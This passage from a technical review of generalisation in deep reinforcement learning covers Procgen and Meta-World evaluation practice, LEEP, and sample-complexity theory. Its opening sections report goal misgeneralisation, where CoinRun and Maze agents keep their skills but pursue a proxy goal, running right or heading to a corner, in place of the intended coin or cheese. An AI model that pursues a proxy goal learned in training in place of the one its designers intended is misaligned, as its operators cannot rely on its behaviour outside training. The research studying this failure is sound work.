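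### A hundred thousand levels with the coin in one place

Even a very large number of levels is not enough if something important never changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun. PPO agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, far more levels than the IMPALA-CNN had needed to close the gap in the original study. In every training level, the coin lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. In the test, it was at a random place that the agent could reach.

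The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward during training, so the agent's experience did not favour either goal.

An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.6-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it jumping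 against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

To see what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues also compared its value estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the agent went straight through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right.

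When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure and found that training with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

Other games needed more variation. In Maze, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

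Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved why a few informative levels may not be enough. Scale the return so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the wrong goal and the right goal call for different behaviour. A policy that follows the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

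$$V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{wrong goal}}\le \alpha .$$

Training never finds the exact optimum and stops within some margin ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, a policy with the wrong goal can count as fully trained. With α = 0.01, for example, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 1% of the available return. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which goal an agent learns also depends on what its network picks up most easily.

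Brown and Young (2026) studied that tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in a new maze every episode, so the agents could not have memorised the mazes. They then put two objects in each maze, testing 276 pairings, and recorded which one the agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the preferred one in about 90% of held-out pairings. Agents tended to prefer objects that matched their training goal in shape over those that matched it in colour.

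Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour in a similar test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The two studies used different objects and colours, so it is hard to generalise about which features an agent will rely on.

Procgen's ordinary test would not reveal any of these errors. If the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, the coin is there in the held-out levels too, so an agent that only runs right can score about as well on them as on the training levels.

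### The gap in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent Procgen papers mostly fix the number of levels and change the agent. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changes one step in the IMPALA-CNN. Near its end, the paper's double-width version of the network has 64 small maps, each recording where in the image the network detected a pattern. The standard design passes all 4,096 values in these maps to the next layer, which holds nearly three quarters of the network's weights. *Impoola* averages each map into a single number, so the next layer receives only 64 values and much less information about exact positions on the screen.

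They trained PPO agents on all 16 games, five times each. They followed the usual protocol on the easy setting, but on the hard setting they used 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, which is twice the levels and half the steps of the original protocol. Hard-setting results from different papers may therefore not be comparable. On the easy setting, their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest standard network and had 35% fewer weights.

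With double-width networks on the easy setting, the two designs scored similarly on the training levels, so the improvement was mostly in generalisation. On the hard setting, the new design scored higher on the training levels as well. It also scored higher when the agents trained on the full distribution of levels, where memorising is useless, so the new design does more than prevent memorisation.

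Trumpp and colleagues think the new design helps because it makes the agent depend less on absolute position. When they shifted all the fish in BigFish by a few pixels, the standard agent's action probabilities changed much more than the new agent's. The new design also helped most in games where the camera does not follow the player.

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) reports returns on both training and new levels for ten games. The researchers trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested them on 100 new levels, with ten runs per game. They compared a plain convolutional network with their own design, which divides the image into regions and learns to ignore most of the connections between them. The table shows six of the games.

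| Game | Best possible score | Plain network, training levels | Plain network, new levels | Sparse network, training levels | Sparse network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 40 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 26.5 | 21.6 |
| Dodgeball | 19 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| FruitBot | 32.4 | 31.2 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Heist | 10 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| Leaper | 10 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Maze | 10 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

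Averaged over all ten games on Procgen's normalised scale, the plain network scores 0.59 on training levels and 0.29 on new ones, while the sparse network scores 0.80 and 0.57. The gap between training and new levels shrank only from 0.30 to 0.24, even though the score on new levels nearly doubled, because the sparse network also learned its training levels much better. The comparison may favour the sparse network, since Horsch and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every network and note that tuning them for each game could help the plain one.

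The plain network's problem differs from game to game. In Leaper, the gap between its scores on training levels and new levels is small because it barely learned the training levels. In Heist, it learned its training levels fairly well but scored 2.0 on new ones. That is below the 3.15 Keshari measured for a player pressing random buttons, although on a different set of levels.

Maze remains hard for both networks. The sparse network has a nearly perfect training score but scores only 5.4 on new mazes, barely above the 5 that a blind agent scores, so it has learned almost nothing that carries over. Horsch and colleagues point out that an agent can ignore little of a maze, because the right move can depend on almost any part of the layout. Two hundred mazes are also very few compared with RandomMazes, where agents needed about 64,000, although those agents could see only part of the maze at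 a time.

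## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

A score of 2.0 on new Heist levels is lower than the 3.15 a random player gets, but Keshari notes that papers almost always report the generalisation gap without such a reference point. Two agents' scores can also differ because they chose actions differently during testing or, in Meta-World, because they were trained on different rewards.

### Random play as a reference point

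Keshari measured the score of a player that acts at random in eight of the 16 Procgen games, using the easy setting. For each game, six PPO agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. Three used the standard IMPALA network, and three used a variant that combines image features at several scales. Each agent then played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on held-out levels. The random player played the same selections of levels, and measuring its score takes only minutes.

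The table gives the average returns on held-out levels. The last two columns are the lower and upper constants of Procgen's normalised return.

| Game | Random player | Trained agents | Blind agent | Upper constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 2.5 | 64 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | −1.5 | 32.4 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 1 | 40 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 5 | 10 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 1.5 | 13 |
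| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 3.5 | 10 |

In five games, the agents clearly beat the random player. In BigFish and BossFight, all six agents scored above it, but the two network designs scored so differently that the averages were too uncertain to confirm that the agents were better. In Heist, the agents did no better than random play. Each Heist level is scored either 0 or 10, so the average scores mean that the agents solved about 29% of the new levels and the random player about 32%. The data can't rule out that the agents are slightly better or slightly worse than random play.

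Heist's generalisation gap of 1.54 is a poor measure of transfer, because there is no sign that the agents carried anything over to new levels. The gap depends mostly on how well they learned their training levels, where they averaged 4.42. The gap grew to 3.94 in the 25-million-step runs. In those runs, the IMPALA network's gap was about one point larger than the other network's, a statistically solid difference. But both networks played new levels about as well as chance, so this difference is weak evidence that either one generalises better.

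Even the random player, which learns nothing, scored higher on Heist's training levels (3.54) than on the held-out ones (3.15). A difference that small could be chance, but it is a reason to measure the random player's score on both sets of levels.

A random player is a weak baseline. In Dodgeball, the trained agents scored more than twice as much as the random player but less than the blind agent, so they had probably learned little about reacting to what was on the screen. In CoinRun, the random player scores below the blind agent, which gives the random player a negative normalised return of (3.28 − 5)/(10 − 5) = −0.34. Papers that report normalised returns for each game therefore already use a stricter reference point than random play. However, the normalising constants are fixed for each game, so they cannot show whether one set of levels is easier than another.

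### Sampling or the most probable action

An agent can choose actions from its policy's probabilities in two common ways. *Sampling* draws an action at random according to the probabilities, as the agent did in training. *Greedy* evaluation always takes the most probable action. The two methods produce nearly the same behaviour if the policy puts 95% on one action, but very different behaviour if the most probable action has 20% and several others have 15%.

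Keshari tested the same six trained agents on the same held-out levels of Miner, a game about digging for diamonds, using both sampling and greedy evaluation. The agents scored 5.93 with sampling, about five times the 1.17 that random play scored. With greedy evaluation they scored 0.60, and all six did worse than random play.

Greedy evaluation lowered the score from 5.72 to 3.57 in CoinRun and from 2.88 to 0.45 in Heist, but raised it from 22.89 to 25.79 in FruitBot. In StarPilot, the difference was within the noise. No correction factor would therefore convert one kind of score into the other.

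The evaluation method also changes the generalisation gap. In Miner, the gap was 1.55 when agents sampled their actions and 0.61 when they acted greedily. The greedy agents appear to generalise better only because they also did badly on the training levels, where they scored 1.21.

One possible reason for the low greedy scores is that an agent with only a slight preference for an action repeats it every time it reaches the same situation. If that action leads nowhere, the agent gets stuck, whereas a player that acts at random eventually does something else. (Some randomness can even be the best choice on an unfamiliar level, because the agent cannot be sure how that level works.)

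Another possible reason for the drop is that several Procgen buttons do the same thing. Three of Miner's actions move the player left. If a policy gives each of them 15% and gives "up" 20%, a player that samples goes left 45% of the time, but a greedy player goes up. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions and choosing the most probable group. This changed the choice on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, yet the scores in both games stayed below the random floor. Duplicate buttons therefore probably do not explain the drop, though the test is rough because it used fixed groups for each game, and some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

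Keshari read the released evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. One trains on the full distribution of levels and has no held-out test. The other eleven all sample actions when they test agents trained with PPO or similar methods. In nine of these eleven, the test code doesn't explicitly specify sampling. Three inherit it as a default setting, and six reuse the sampling code from training.

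The audit mostly supports comparisons between those projects, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong. The risk is that someone will unknowingly compare these scores with greedy ones. Six of the projects also report a running average over recent episodes collected during training. The policy changes over those episodes, so the average does not measure any single version of the agent.

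The study was done by one independent researcher, who tested one algorithm on half of Procgen's games. The main runs lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the standard 25 million, and the agents' average normalised score on held-out levels was only 0.19. Agents this early in training tend to spread probability across many actions, which is when the choice between sampling and greedy evaluation matters most. Longer runs in three games gave mixed results. In Heist, greedy evaluation still scored 0.92, far below the random floor, while in StarPilot it scored slightly higher than sampling. The size of the effect in well-trained agents across the whole suite is unknown.

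### Why a spread-out policy may still be a good one

Researchers often log a policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_{a} p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action, and with 15 actions its maximum is ln 15, about 2.71. High entropy does not necessarily mean that the agent has learned little.

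Keshari checked this reading by flagging every game in which the agents' entropy was at least 2.0. This flagged six of the eight games, but the agents clearly beat the random player in four of them. Miner's entropy was 2.09, or 77% of the maximum, even though its agents scored five times as much as the random player. BigFish was not flagged because its entropy was 1.97, although its agents were not clearly better than random.

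Duplicate buttons inflate the measured entropy. An agent that is certain it should go left but divides its probability evenly among three buttons that all move left has an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10. To find such duplicates, Keshari copied 400 states from each game, tried all 15 actions from each, and compared the next few frames. FruitBot had only four distinct actions and StarPilot eleven. Choices between actions with identical effects accounted for 32% to 66% of the measured entropy. PPO also rewards the agent for entropy during training, which keeps entropy high even in agents that play well.

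The threshold of 2.0 was Keshari's own choice, and several games are close to it. At 2.1, FruitBot and Miner would no longer be flagged. Entropy can be a reason to compare an agent with the random floor, but it cannot replace that comparison.

### Meta-World's two reward functions

Meta-World reports success rates, but its agents learn from a *dense reward*, which gives credit for partial progress at every step. The benchmark has used two sets of these rewards. The designers wrote the first, V1, for a single task in which the arm moves an object past a wall, and adapted it to other tasks by removing steps. In the pick-and-place task, it reaches about 1,200 per step. The second, V2, consists of 50 mostly separate functions whose values range from about 0 to 10.

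At some point Meta-World's V2 rewards overwrote its V1 rewards, one of the undocumented changes that McLean and colleagues say made published results hard to compare. Multi-task SAC had a success rate of 39.5% on MT10 in the first Meta-World publication, according to Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, and 68.3% in the 2021 edition by Yu and colleagues. McLean and colleagues trace the first figure to V1 and the second to V2, so the increase does not show that the algorithm got better. Other settings may also have changed.

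McLean and colleagues then reran three newer methods with both sets of rewards. All three divide a network between tasks in different ways:

- Soft modularisation, from Yang and colleagues, sends each task along its own weighted route through shared modules.
- PaCo, from *PaCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), builds each task's network as a weighted blend of a few shared sets of weights.
- MOORE, from *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, 2023), has several sub-networks and forces them to represent the situation in different ways.

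The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | MT10, rerun with V1 | MT10, rerun with V2 | MT10, published | MT50, rerun with V1 | MT50, rerun with V2 | MT50, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft modularisation | 71.4 | 84.9 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 61.0 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 18.6 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 72.9 |

In the PaCo row, the effect of the reward change is the 47-point difference between the two reruns, 26.2% and 73.6%. The drop from 85.4% to 26.2% does not measure that effect, because Sun and colleagues had already used V2.

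The remaining 12-point gap, from 73.6% to 85.4%, probably comes from two stabilising steps. When the training error on a task becomes too large, PaCo leaves that task out of the update and resets its blending weights. Without these steps, Sun and colleagues' own ten runs averaged 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. McLean and colleagues compare their rerun with that 71.6% in their appendix, so they apparently left the steps out.

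The methods also rank differently in the reruns than in the published scores. On MT10, MOORE's published score is 17 points above soft modularisation's, but in the reruns soft modularisation scored higher with both sets of rewards, though only slightly with V2.

Mixing reward versions does not fully explain the reversal. In the MOORE paper, Hendawy and colleagues compared their method with a soft modularisation score of 63.0%, which they copied from Sun and colleagues' rerun on V2. McLean and colleagues got 84.9% for soft modularisation, also on V2. MOORE's large lead in its own paper therefore depended on a baseline score far below what other researchers got with the same method. On MT50 the order is less certain, because McLean and colleagues report 65.3% for MOORE in their main comparison and 72.0% in an appendix.

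Some older results may be impossible to check. PCGrad, which adjusts the updates when tasks pull the network in opposing directions, has a published score of 90% on MT10, but McLean and colleagues reached only 70.5%. They suspect the original experiments used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

### What the critic's loss adds

McLean and colleagues also looked at why agents did worse with the V1 rewards. SAC's critic learns by reducing the squared error between its predicted return and a target computed from the rewards. If rewards are 100 times larger, the same relative error produces a squared error 10,000 times larger. A multi-task version of SAC trained on MT10 had a much lower critic loss and a higher success rate with V2 than with V1. All five multi-task methods tested did better with V2. McLean and colleagues conclude that an agent's success is tied to how well its critic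 can predict returns.

The comparison alone cannot establish this. Smaller rewards automatically reduce the critic's loss, even if its predictions are no better in relative terms, and V2 also differs from V1 in what it rewards. The meta-learning results give some further support to an explanation based on reward scale. MAML, which estimated values with a simple linear fit instead of a critic trained by gradient descent, did about equally well with both sets of rewards. RL², whose network receives the raw rewards as input, did much worse with V1. Large rewards in one task can also interfere with learning in the others.

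Meta-World users can now choose the V1 or V2 reward functions through a setting described in the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*, part of the benchmark's documentation. Both remain in use. For example, *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports results on the V1 version of MT10.

### What a comparable score needs to state

To interpret a Procgen score, readers need to know the number of training levels, the difficulty setting, the total number of training steps, the rule for choosing actions, and a random agent's score on both the training and test levels. For Meta-World, they need to know the reward version, whether the goals move, the number of steps, the episode length, and the definition of success. For both benchmarks, they also need to know the number of independent training runs, or seeds, and how the researchers combined their results.

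The number of training steps can change a score greatly. When Sun and colleagues trained a separate SAC agent for each MT10 task, the agents averaged 61.9% after 2 million steps per task and about 95% after 5 million. Researchers also count steps differently. Sun and colleagues' main runs used 2 million per task, or 20 million in all, while *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* uses 2 million for all ten tasks together.

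Scores on slow tasks depend on episode length. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) tested the hand-written programs that come with Meta-World. The one for "disassemble" succeeded 50% of the time in 150-step episodes and 91% of the time in 200-step episodes.

Studies also define success differently. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows Meta-World's original rule, which counts an episode as successful if the object is close enough to the goal at any moment. Other researchers require the object to be there at the end of the episode, which is harder.

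Some papers report the best test score an agent reached during training. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations* (Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau, 2021) points out that testing more often raises this score, because there are more chances of a lucky result. In that study, each of the 200 tests covered 500 episodes across ten runs. An agent with a 70% chance of success in every episode would score about 75% in the best of 200 such tests by luck alone. Sun and colleagues avoid this by testing only the final policy.

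When a score is based on few runs, one good run can dominate it. Sodhani and colleagues got 61% on MT10 with a multi-headed version of SAC, averaged over ten runs, while Yu and colleagues had reported 88% from a single run. Luck may not be the only reason for the gap. Yang and colleagues, using three runs per setting, got 85% with the same method when every task had a fixed goal and 67% when the goals moved.

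The choice of test levels also adds randomness to Procgen scores. Unless researchers fix a seed, each test uses a different subset of levels. When Keshari compared two networks on Heist with three such subsets, the *p*-value for the difference in their held-out scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who tested on only one subset could have found the difference significant or not, depending on the subset.

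Full reporting does not guarantee that others can repeat a result. *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a failed attempt to reproduce Sodhani and colleagues' results. The attempt used their code and settings, the same version of Meta-World, and averages over 10 or 20 runs.

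## Why can an agent that does well on every training level fail on a new one?

PPO agents trained on 200 mazes in Procgen's Maze score above 9 out of 10 on those mazes but only between 5 and 6 on new ones, where a blind agent scores 5. The usual explanation is that the network has memorised the training mazes. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better networks would reduce this gap but not remove it. An agent with few training levels will misjudge some new ones, and ordinary training never teaches it how to act when its judgement may be wrong.

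One example is a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters live. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map earns more reward. A new zoo has a new map, and if the robot reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows. It never learned to do so, because looking earned less reward in every training zoo.

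### Guessing the label of a picture

Ghosh and colleagues tested this idea with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and guesses its category. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again at the same picture. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses.

In one experiment, an agent learned to classify 10,000 pictures using DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. Two variants did equally well on the training pictures but better on new ones. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories from most to least likely.

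As a small example, suppose that after training, the agent can determine only that a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2.

| Strategy | Wrong guesses if it is a shirt | Wrong guesses if it is a coat | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Guess at random, 80% shirt and 20% coat | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Guess at random, 67% shirt and 33% coat | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
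| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Always guessing "shirt" incurs no penalty in 80% of cases and a 20-point penalty in the rest, so the average penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4. An agent that guesses at random, picking the correct label with probability *q* each time, makes (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong guesses on average before it gets it right. If it guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time, its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, when later penalties are not discounted, an agent without memory does best by picking each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here √0.8 is twice √0.2, so the best chance of guessing "shirt" is two-thirds. An agent that remembers its first guess can do much better, because it knows the answer after one mistake.

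If the agent had only one guess, "shirt" would be the best answer and this problem would not arise. A supervised classifier likewise answers only once. In reinforcement learning, the agent's mistakes determine what it faces next, and repeating the same mistake does more harm in a longer episode.

Training cannot teach the agent any of this, because once it knows the label of every training picture, all four strategies give the right answer on the first try and incur no penalty.

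### The epistemic POMDP

In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. Maze is not formally a POMDP, since the picture shows the whole maze, but Ghosh and colleagues claim that limited training makes it behave like one on new levels. They call the resulting problem the *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and not from chance in the game.

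The construction starts from the agent's training experience *D*, which is compatible with many possible sets of rules for the game as a whole. Each candidate *M* is a complete decision process that covers all levels, including the unseen ones. In the picture problem, one *M* is one complete assignment of labels to pictures. A probability distribution *P*(*M* | *D*) expresses how plausible each candidate is after training. An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of one *M* from this distribution. The agent then plays in *M* and sees the state as usual, but it does not see which *M* it is in. Its expected return is

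$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where *J*_*M*(π) is the return of policy π under the rules *M*. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the return one should expect on the real test, as long as the beliefs held before training were sound. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is then also the best possible policy for new levels. For a game like Maze, though, nobody can write those beliefs down.

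The best policy generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which rules apply. The best policy without memory is generally somewhat random. A policy that maximises return under rules that fit all the training levels can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Most of these results come from older theory about POMDPs.

A policy that is optimal in nearly every possible game can still do worse on average than random play, although one that is optimal in all of them cannot. The proof uses two possible games. In game A, pressing a button earns 1 point per step. In game B, it loses, say, 199 points. If the agent is 99% sure that it is in A, "always press" is the optimal policy with 99% probability, yet it earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1 per step on average. A player that presses at random half the time loses only 0.5 per step on average.

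When an agent doesn't know which game it is playing, its best action can be one that is not the best choice in any of the games. Suppose there are two equally likely games and two buttons. The first button earns 1 point in one game and loses 2 in the other, and the second button does the reverse. Pressing either button earns −0.5 points on average, so an agent without memory should do nothing and score 0. An agent with memory could press a button once, see the reward, and know from then on which button to press.

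These results may explain why randomness improved generalisation in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, and why Keshari's Miner agents did worse than random play when they always took their most probable action. But randomness helps only at some decisions. Ghosh and colleagues describe a series of left-or-right forks where the agent reaches the goal only by going the correct way every time. The correct way is the same at every fork and is equally likely to be left or right. After a failed attempt, the agent starts again. The best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the first fork and keeps to it, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. With ten forks, an agent that also has a 10% chance of departing from that direction at each later fork succeeds in about 19% of attempts. An agent that always goes left never succeeds if the correct way is right. PPO's bonus for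 varied actions does not depend on where the agent lacks knowledge, so it encourages randomness at the later forks as well as the first.

### LEEP, an ensemble that shares its doubts

Because nobody can compute the true distribution over possible games, Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a small group of policies. Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), works as follows:

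1. It draws a set of levels at random from the training levels, with replacement, for each of four policies. The sets overlap, but each leaves out some levels and so stands for a slightly different guess about the game.
2. Each policy plays its own levels and learns with PPO.
3. Each policy also pays a penalty for differing from a combined policy, which gives every action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
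4. At test time, the combined policy plays.

For a policy π_*i*, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\pi_i)=L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_j \pi_j(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_j \pi_j(a'\mid s)}$$

where *D*_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and α sets the size of the penalty. If three policies are certain that the agent should go left and the fourth is certain that it should go right, an average would give left 75%. LEEP's rule gives each direction 50%, since it does not dismiss an option that even one policy supports. Where all four agree, the combined policy acts as decisively as they do.

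A proof motivates the penalty by showing that a single policy will do well in the approximate epistemic POMDP if each member does well on its own sample and the single policy can imitate all of them closely. The proof requires a very large penalty weight α, about 3.5 million with four policies, rewards of up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.999. Ghosh and colleagues used α = 1, which they found by a search on Maze, so the guarantee does not cover the version they ran.

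LEEP was compared with PPO on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four games with large generalisation gaps, using 200 training levels and five runs per game. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in BigFish, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was lower than that of the untrained, random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

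Part of LEEP's gain came from having several policies. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and replacing the maximum with an average also lowered the score. Ghosh and colleagues then compared LEEP with Distral, a similarly structured multi-task method that trains separate policies for separate tasks and pulls them towards a shared one. Distral learned the training levels faster but did not generalise better. It is designed to make the given tasks easier to solve, whereas LEEP uses overlapping samples of levels to stop its policies from fitting individual levels too closely.

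*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) later reported less favourable results from training both algorithms on 200 levels for 50 million steps, with eight runs per game.

| Game | Best possible score | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | LEEP, training levels | LEEP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Heist | 10 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
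| BigFish | 40 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Dodgeball | 19 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Miner | 13 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

LEEP again beat PPO on new levels in all four of the original games. But it scored lower than PPO on the training levels in Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, whereas Ghosh and colleagues had found its training scores equal or higher. Some of the reduction in the gap between training and new levels therefore came from learning the training levels less well. In Miner, LEEP barely learned anything, scoring 0.8 on new levels, below the 1.17 that Keshari measured for random play. Its scores also stayed near the bottom of the scale in BossFight and StarPilot after 25 million steps. One possible reason is that its four policies share the experience that PPO uses to train one, though doubling the training did not help in Miner.

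### How many environments does the theory ask for?

If missing information is the trouble, theory might say how many training environments are enough. The answer depends heavily on what "enough" means.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that no amount of training can ensure an agent comes close to the best possible return in each new environment if it cannot practise there. This is the stricter of the two targets they consider. Their proof uses environments that look alike but call for opposite actions. In some families of such environments, every policy falls short of the best possible return by at least 0.5 on average, on a scale where the top return is 1.

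The other target is to do nearly as well as the best *single* policy does on average across environments. The number of training environments needed grows in proportion to log(*N*)/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall and *N* measures the size of the set of candidate policies. Halving ε takes four times as many environments, as in supervised learning, so reaching this target is a fairly ordinary statistical problem. However, even the best single policy may do poorly on each individual level.

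*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) instead studies how much interaction the agent needs. Its assumptions seem generous. All environments share the same states and actions, their rewards differ only slightly, and a single policy is optimal from the starting state in every one of them. Each environment is easy to solve on its own. The agent can draw new environments without using any queries and can try any action in any state, with each try counting as one query.

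Even so, some families of environments require a number of queries on the order of

$$\min\{|A|^{H},\,2^{d}\}$$

to find, with a probability of at least one half, a policy whose average return is within 0.25 of the best simple (linear) policy. Here |*A*| is the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode and *d* the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions and 50 steps, the first term is about 10^15. The proof hides the shared good policy in a branching tree. Small differences in reward, on the order of 1/*H* per step, are enough to make the best path in one environment look unlike the best path in another, so the agent may have to try almost every path.

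Whether those differences matter depends on their size. If the rewards in two environments differ by at most ξ at every step, any policy's return over *H* steps differs by at most ξ*H* between them. In a 100-step game with ξ = 0.0001, the returns differ by at most 0.01, so an agent that solves one environment has practically solved them all.

This lower bound does not explain the Procgen results. It counts only queries, not environments, so it can't be used to work out how many levels an agent needs. It is also a worst-case bound, which means that some hard families exist, but nobody has shown that mazes or chairs are among them.

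Malik and colleagues also give a condition that makes generalisation possible with a manageable amount of data. One policy must be nearly optimal from *every* state in every environment, and all environments must react to actions in the same predictable way. Their algorithm then samples *n* environments at each step of the episode, with

$$n=\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

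where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 100 steps, 15 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 11 million environments per step. The number grows only polynomially, which is what theorists mean by tractable, but it is no guide to practice. The assumption also rules out Maze, where the same button moves the mouse in one level and runs it into a wall in another. Malik and colleagues themselves call the result several steps removed from practice.

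A third line of work studies the policy that Ghosh and colleagues recommend, which makes the best use of its uncertainty. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) estimates the distribution of tasks from *n* training tasks, trains an agent on the estimate, and bounds how far the agent falls short of that policy. In the best case, the bound shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/(2+*d*)), where *d* is now the number of dimensions in which the tasks vary. If tasks differ only in where on a semicircle the goal lies, *d* is 1 and halving the bound takes about eight times as many tasks. With ten dimensions, it takes about 4,000 times as many. *MAMBA* (2024) shows that the number of tasks needed grows less steeply with *d* if the tasks break down into separate sub-tasks and the analysis uses that structure.

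These are upper limits on the data needed, so an agent may need far less. Ordinary PPO agents needed far less in RandomMazes, where training on 64,000 levels reduced the gap to one percentage point, although mazes vary in far more than ten ways.

### Exploring at test time

When the policies in its ensemble disagree, LEEP acts almost at random. That works when there are only two labels to choose from, but a mouse that moves at random in a large maze mostly goes back and forth. ExpGen, by Zisselman and colleagues, replaces the random actions with a policy trained to explore.

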